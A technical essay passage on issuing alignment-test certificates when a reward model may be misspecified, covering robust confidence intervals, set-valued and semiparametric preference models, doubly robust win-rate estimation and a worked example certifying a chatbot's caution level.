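A tester who cannot show that a reward model is right can still issue a certificate if its claim allows for the model being wrong. The tester can widen the margin of error, assume less about how people choose, combine two models so that only one has to be right, or certify a quantity that is meaningful without the model. Each approach still needs assumptions, but weaker ones. Apart from one method for ranking language models, the work below comes from econometrics and research on training, so its use in alignment tests is mostly a proposal.

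### Intervals that widen with the misfit

An ordinary confidence interval allows only for sampling error. Andrews and colleagues, in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, construct one that allows for a wrong model, leaving sampling error aside at first. If the model has $k$ implications and $p$ parameters, the interval is

$$\theta^* \pm t_{k-p}\,\sqrt{\frac{J}{k-p}}\;\sigma,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the pseudo-true value of the quantity of interest, $J$ is the total squared misfit and $\sigma$ measures how strongly errors in the model carry over to that quantity. The factor $t_{k-p}$ is the critical value of a t-distribution with $k-p$ degrees of freedom.

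The formula is the usual one for a regression, with the model's errors in place of random noise. If errors of a given size are equally likely in every direction, the visible misfit indicates how large the hidden errors probably are. $J/(k-p)$ is the average squared error per visible direction, and the t-distribution accounts for the uncertainty in averaging over only a few directions.

In the earlier example with a stock reply, the best line through the log-odds at caution levels 0.5, 1 and 1.5 was flat at 0.83. Three implications and two parameters leave only one visible direction, so the critical value is 12.7. The resulting 95% interval for the log-odds at a caution level of 2 runs from −3.1 to 4.8, which contains the true value of 0 but is too wide to support a certificate.

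Suppose the tester also measures levels 0.75 and 1.25. This gives three visible directions, lowers the critical value to 3.2, and narrows the interval to between 0.30 and 1.45, which no longer contains the true value. The formula treats the misfit as a sample of errors with no preferred direction, but here all the errors come from a single downward bend, which continues beyond the tested levels.

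This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's guarantee concerns beliefs held before seeing the data. Anyone who thinks that the model is right on average, and that no direction of error is more likely than another, should beforehand give the interval a 95% chance of containing the truth. Andrews and colleagues point out that no useful interval could keep such a guarantee after the data are in. The people covered by the guarantee may be nearly certain of conflicting answers, and only an interval containing every number would satisfy them all.

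The method is attractive because the tester does not have to specify how large the errors might be. The tester only chooses weights on the model's implications, and these weights express beliefs about where errors are more likely. The same formula works in finite samples if the combined effect of sampling noise and misspecification has no preferred direction. It gives no interval for a just-identified model, because such a model has no visible directions.

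A more familiar approach is to assume a fixed limit $d$ on the total size of the error. The values that remain possible are then

$$\theta^* \pm \sigma\sqrt{d^2 - J},$$

so a worse fit gives a narrower range. With three levels and $d = 0.25$, a perfect fit would leave a margin of 0.38 around the prediction for a caution of 2. The actual misfit of 0.04 leaves a margin of 0.22, and a misfit of 0.0625 would leave a single point. The misfit uses up part of the permitted error, so less remains for the hidden part. That is sound reasoning if the tester really knows $d$, but a surprisingly bad fit is usually a reason to doubt the limit. Andrews and colleagues note that earlier work by Armstrong and Kolesár avoids the problem with intervals of fixed length.

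### Models that leave a question open

A tester can also write a model that predicts a range of choices instead of a single probability. Suppose the shopper from an earlier section notices the cheaper pack of peanuts on 20% of trips to one shop and 50% of trips to another, and buys it nine times out of ten when she does. The cheaper pack then accounts for 18% of purchases in the first shop and 45% in the second. A tester who makes no assumption about how often she notices it can conclude only that the reward difference in its favour is at least −0.2, a wide range that includes the true difference of 2.2.

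Suppose the tester assumes instead that she notices the cheap pack at least half the time in both shops. Her purchases in the first shop then imply that she picks it 18% to 36% of the time when she notices it, while those in the second shop imply 45% to 90%. No reward difference fits both ranges, so the data contradict the model. A smaller error in the assumption might have left a very narrow range of possible reward differences, which the tester could mistake for precise knowledge.

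Kaido and Molinari, in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, replace the empty set with a pseudo-true set, which is never empty. It contains the parameter values that bring the model's nearest prediction as close as possible to the data, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To build a confidence set, the researcher keeps each candidate value at which the slope of the log-likelihood is close enough to zero. In large samples, the confidence set includes each member of the pseudo-true set with at least 95% probability, whether or not the model is correct.

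The main example is a model of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. When only one firm can make a profit, the model does not determine which one enters. In one version, the researcher sometimes records a market characteristic wrongly. However rare these mistakes are, they leave the usual set of parameter values empty, while the pseudo-true set keeps the curved shape it would have without them.

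That good behaviour is not guaranteed. In the peanut example, with equal numbers of trips to each shop, the pseudo-true set is a single reward difference of about −0.3, which slightly favours the wrong pack. Kaido and Molinari prove that their set is never empty, but their general result allows it to shrink to a point when the model is slightly wrong. They defend the target because models are only approximations, so researchers often estimate pseudo-true sets in practice. For a certificate about what people want, dropping the assumption about noticing protects the tester better than covering the pseudo-true set that results from that assumption.

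### An unknown choice rule

The logistic rule is another assumption that a tester can drop. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\Phi$ is an unknown increasing function. Economists call this a single-index model, because everything about a pair of answers affects the choice through one number, the difference in reward.

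People's choices can still reveal the rewards, up to scale. If people prefer A to B as often as they prefer B to C, the two reward differences must be equal, whatever $\Phi$ is. The difference between A and C is then twice as large, so the share who prefer A to C shows how $\Phi$ responds when the difference doubles. Kallus proves that a sufficiently rich set of comparisons among three or more answers rules out any other pattern of relative differences.

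The paper's aim is to train a policy that earns the highest average reward while staying within a fixed distance of a reference policy. It proposes three ways to do this:

- PSPO finds the increasing choice rule that best fits the data for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood.
- OSPO estimates the choice rule by averaging people's choices over pairs with similar predicted reward differences. This method cannot tell a reward from its negative, so a final step checks which of the two agrees with people's choices.
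- RSPO avoids estimating the choice rule. It looks for a policy whose predicted reward differences are larger for pairs in which people chose the first answer than for pairs in which they chose the second.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs, Kallus gradually moved the true choice rule away from the logistic one. At the largest departure, an answer with a reward advantage of 1 won only 56% of comparisons, and one with an advantage of 2 won 94%. All the methods did well when the logistic rule was correct. DPO, which assumes that rule, got worse as the departure grew. So did RSPO, because its practical version uses a logistic approximation. PSPO was less accurate, but the departure hardly affected it, and OSPO performed best throughout.

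A second experiment trained the small language model Qwen3-0.6B on simulated preferences over answers to 5,000 prompts, with another model's scores as the true reward. DPO again deteriorated and the new methods held up better, but this time RSPO was the most stable and the other two were noisy. The experiment had only four repetitions, so it supports the general pattern more than any ranking of the methods.

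This approach would fix the earlier case where people answer at random in 20% of comparisons, because their chance of choosing an option still rises with its reward advantage. It would not fix an assumed reward with the wrong shape. With caution levels 0, 0.5 and 1 and an assumed reward of $\theta x$, the two half-unit steps have the same predicted reward difference. Any choice rule therefore predicts the same share for both, but the actual shares differ. Kallus expects each method to converge to its own pseudo-true policy when the policy class is wrong in this way, but proves nothing about that case.

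The rule $\Phi$ also must be the same for every pair. If some questions are harder to judge than others, a tester might assume only that the better answer wins more than half the time. As Kallus explains, the tester can then generally learn from the data which answer in a pair is better, but not by how much.

Dropping the logistic rule removes the unit of reward, so a certificate's tolerance of 0.5 no longer means anything. The tester would have to state the tolerance relative to something people can compare, for example as half of what they gain when caution rises from 0 to 1.

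### Two models, one of which may be wrong

An estimator is doubly robust if it uses two models and converges to the right answer when either is correct. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training. Its method first estimates how often people would prefer a given system's answers to a reference system's, which is also a natural quantity for an alignment test to measure.

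The data are comparisons between pairs of answers from the reference system. One way to use them is to fit a preference model, which need not be Bradley-Terry, and predict how the new system's answers would do. Another is to reweight the comparisons, so that an answer counts more if the new system gives it more often than the reference system does. Xu and colleagues start with the prediction and add a correction, which is the average over all comparisons of

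$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right](z - g).$$

Here $z$ is 1 if people preferred answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and 0 otherwise, $g$ is the preference model's predicted probability, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities with which the new and reference systems give each answer.

Suppose the reference system includes an overdose warning in half its answers, the new system always includes one, and people prefer an answer with a warning 70% of the time. When both systems give a warning, each wins half the time, so the new system's true win rate is 60%. A useless preference model that predicts 50% for every pair gives an estimated win rate of 50%. The weights are 2 for an answer with a warning and 0 for one without, and the correction adds exactly 10 percentage points.

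If the tester wrongly believes that the reference system warns in 80% of its answers, the weight falls from 2 to 1.25 and the correction to 6.25 points. With the useless preference model, the estimate is then 56.25%, which is 3.75 points too low. When both models are wrong, the bias is the product of their errors, in this case the preference model's 10-point error times the 37.5% error in the weights. With a correct preference model, the estimate is 60% despite the wrong weights, because the prediction errors average out to zero.

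Xu and colleagues checked this on computer-generated film reviews, where they knew the true win rate was 68.1%. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with one that had not been trained for the task, or both. Over 500 simulations, the error was large when both models were wrong, and it barely fell beyond 800 comparisons. It was much smaller when either model was right, and it was close to zero with 1,500 comparisons when both were right.

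The training method then searches for the policy with the highest estimated win rate, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference system. On a summarisation task, an AI judge preferred the method's summaries to those of seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On a dialogue task, the version that used a Bradley-Terry model beat PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, 57% of the time and did about as well as DPO. These results suggest that the method trains good models, but they do not isolate the effect of double robustness.

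The approach may suit testing better than training, because a tester can generate the comparison answers with a system whose probabilities are known. The weights are then correct by design, so a bad preference model doesn't bias the estimate, though it does make it less precise.

The main limitation is coverage, or how often the reference system gives the answers being evaluated. In Gans's example, the reference system gives the rare answer 2% of the time, so the estimate for a system that always gives it would weight those few comparisons by 50. If the reference system never gives an answer, the comparisons contain no information about it, and the estimate depends entirely on the preference model. The estimate is also a win rate, so it does not measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

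### Targets that exist without the model

A tester can choose a target that does not depend on whether the assumed reward model is true. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* defines a language model's score by the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to people's preferences. The paper treats average win rate and a score based on a random walk between language models in the same way.

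The paper also provides a valid error margin when a machine learning model estimates the preferences. It corrects the estimate with people's actual choices, much as Xu and colleagues do, and gives more weight to pairs that people rarely judged. In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true scores in 85% to 97% of runs. Intervals computed by inserting the model's predictions directly into the formula for the score contained them in only 5% to 20% of runs, because they didn't account for errors in the predictions.

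A tester can also give the machine learning model an AI judge's opinion as an input. A good judge makes the scores more precise, and the intervals stay valid even if the judge is bad, because human choices still determine the correction. The estimator of the declared approximation was more accurate than one that assumed the Bradley-Terry model when preferences did not follow that model. It was less accurate when they did, so the extra protection reduces precision somewhat in that case.

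The three targets produced somewhat different rankings of 20 language models on Chatbot Arena data with 32,980 prompts, so a tester has to name the target before seeing the results. The method also needs every pair to have a reasonable chance of being compared, and it fails if people skip comparisons for unrecorded reasons related to their preferences.

For behaviour over time, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that a tester can compare two policies without knowing the reward, by using the logarithm of each action's probability in its place. Under the causal entropy model, this substitute differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so it gives the right difference in value between any two policies.

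In the earlier example, a person with a discount rate of 0.9 takes an unpleasant course 73% of the time. The logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27 are −0.31 and −1.31, so always taking the course is worth 1 more than always skipping it. This difference is correct whether the course gives a reward of −8 now and 10 later, or −179 now and 200 later. The standard of Brown and colleagues, the shortfall from the best policy, is also a difference in value between policies, so under these assumptions a tester could check it without choosing among the rewards that fit.

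The assumptions are strong. People must follow the causal entropy model, and the tester must know their discount rate. The policies must also operate in the environment where the tester observed people. If people do not follow the model, the calculated difference still summarises their behaviour, but it need not describe what they want.

In simulations with 2,500 to 10,000 observed trajectories, van der Laan and colleagues' intervals contained the true value 90% to 97% of the time. With 10,000 trajectories, their correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent that adapts to a restricted set of options.

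They also applied the method to 731 episodes of illness among American workers, and estimated the effect of preventing anyone from seeing a doctor in the first three days. The estimated policy value rose by about 0.4, because the measure leaves out the random part of people's choices. In the course example, requiring the person to take the course raises the average reward from 0.73 to 1. But if the person skips it for good reasons that the data do not record, losing the choice makes them 0.31 worse off overall. A tester who uses this measure has to decide whether such choices are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour cannot settle that kind of normative assumption.

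### A certificate for the caution example

Suppose a developer wants to certify a chatbot whose medical answers have a caution level of 1.5, but people have judged only less cautious answers. A certificate that allows for a wrong reward model could state the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | The log-odds that people prefer the chatbot's answer to a stock reply |
| Standard | At least 0.5, which means that 62% prefer the chatbot's answer |
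| Test design | Answers with caution levels 0, 0.5 and 1, each compared with the stock reply 10,000 times |
| Fit | The data reject a straight line, with a J-statistic of about 90 against a limit of 3.84 |
| Allowed misspecification | The slope of the log-odds changes by at most $M$ per unit of caution |
| Situations covered | Questions and raters like those in the test, and answers that differ from the tested ones only in caution |

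The target is defined without a reward model, since log-odds are another way to write a percentage. The tester needs a model only to infer the value at 1.5 from the tested levels. The tester does not know that the true log-odds are $2x - x^2$, whose slope changes by 2 per unit of $x$.

The log-odds are 0.75 at a caution of 0.5 and 1 at a caution of 1, so a line through them reaches 1.25 at a caution of 1.5. If the slope can change by up to $M$ per unit of caution, the true value at a caution of $x$ can lie below this line by as much as $M(x-0.5)(x-1)/2$, which is $0.25M$ here. Allowing for sampling error at the 5% level subtracts another 0.08. The lower limit is therefore $1.17 - 0.25M$, and the chatbot gets the certificate if this is at least 0.5.

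The same calculation applies to chatbots with other levels of caution. These limits assume that the observed shares equal the true ones.

| Allowance $M$ | Lower limit at caution 1.25 | Lower limit at caution 1.5 | Lower limit at caution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07, certified | 1.17, certified | 1.37, certified |
| 1 | 0.97, certified | 0.92, certified | 0.62, certified |
| 2 | 0.88, certified | 0.67, certified | −0.13, not certified |
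| 3 | 0.79, certified | 0.42, not certified | −0.88, not certified |
| 7 | 0.41, not certified | −0.58, not certified | −3.88, not certified |
| True value | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0 |

The chatbot with a caution of 2 is misaligned by the stated standard, but it gets a false certificate when the allowance $M$ is 0 or 1. The data rule out both values. The measured slope falls by 2 per unit between levels 0 and 1, so $M$ must be at least 1.65 after accounting for sampling error. If the tester had skipped level 0, the data could not have ruled out any allowance, and the false certificate at $M = 1$ would have looked sound.

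The data do not set an upper limit on $M$, so a tester who is unsure what value to use can report the largest $M$ at which the certificate still holds. This is about 6.0 for a caution of 1.25, 2.7 for a caution of 1.5, and 1.2 for a caution of 2. A reader who thinks the slope could change by 4 per unit would accept only the certificate for a caution of 1.25.

The method of Andrews and colleagues does not require the tester to choose $M$, but with three tested levels its interval at a caution of 1.5 runs from −2.4 to 5.5, so it would certify nothing. Collecting different data is often the best remedy. If people directly compared the stock reply with answers at a caution of 2, about half would prefer the stock reply. The chatbot would then fail the test, and this result would not depend on any assumption about the shape of the reward.
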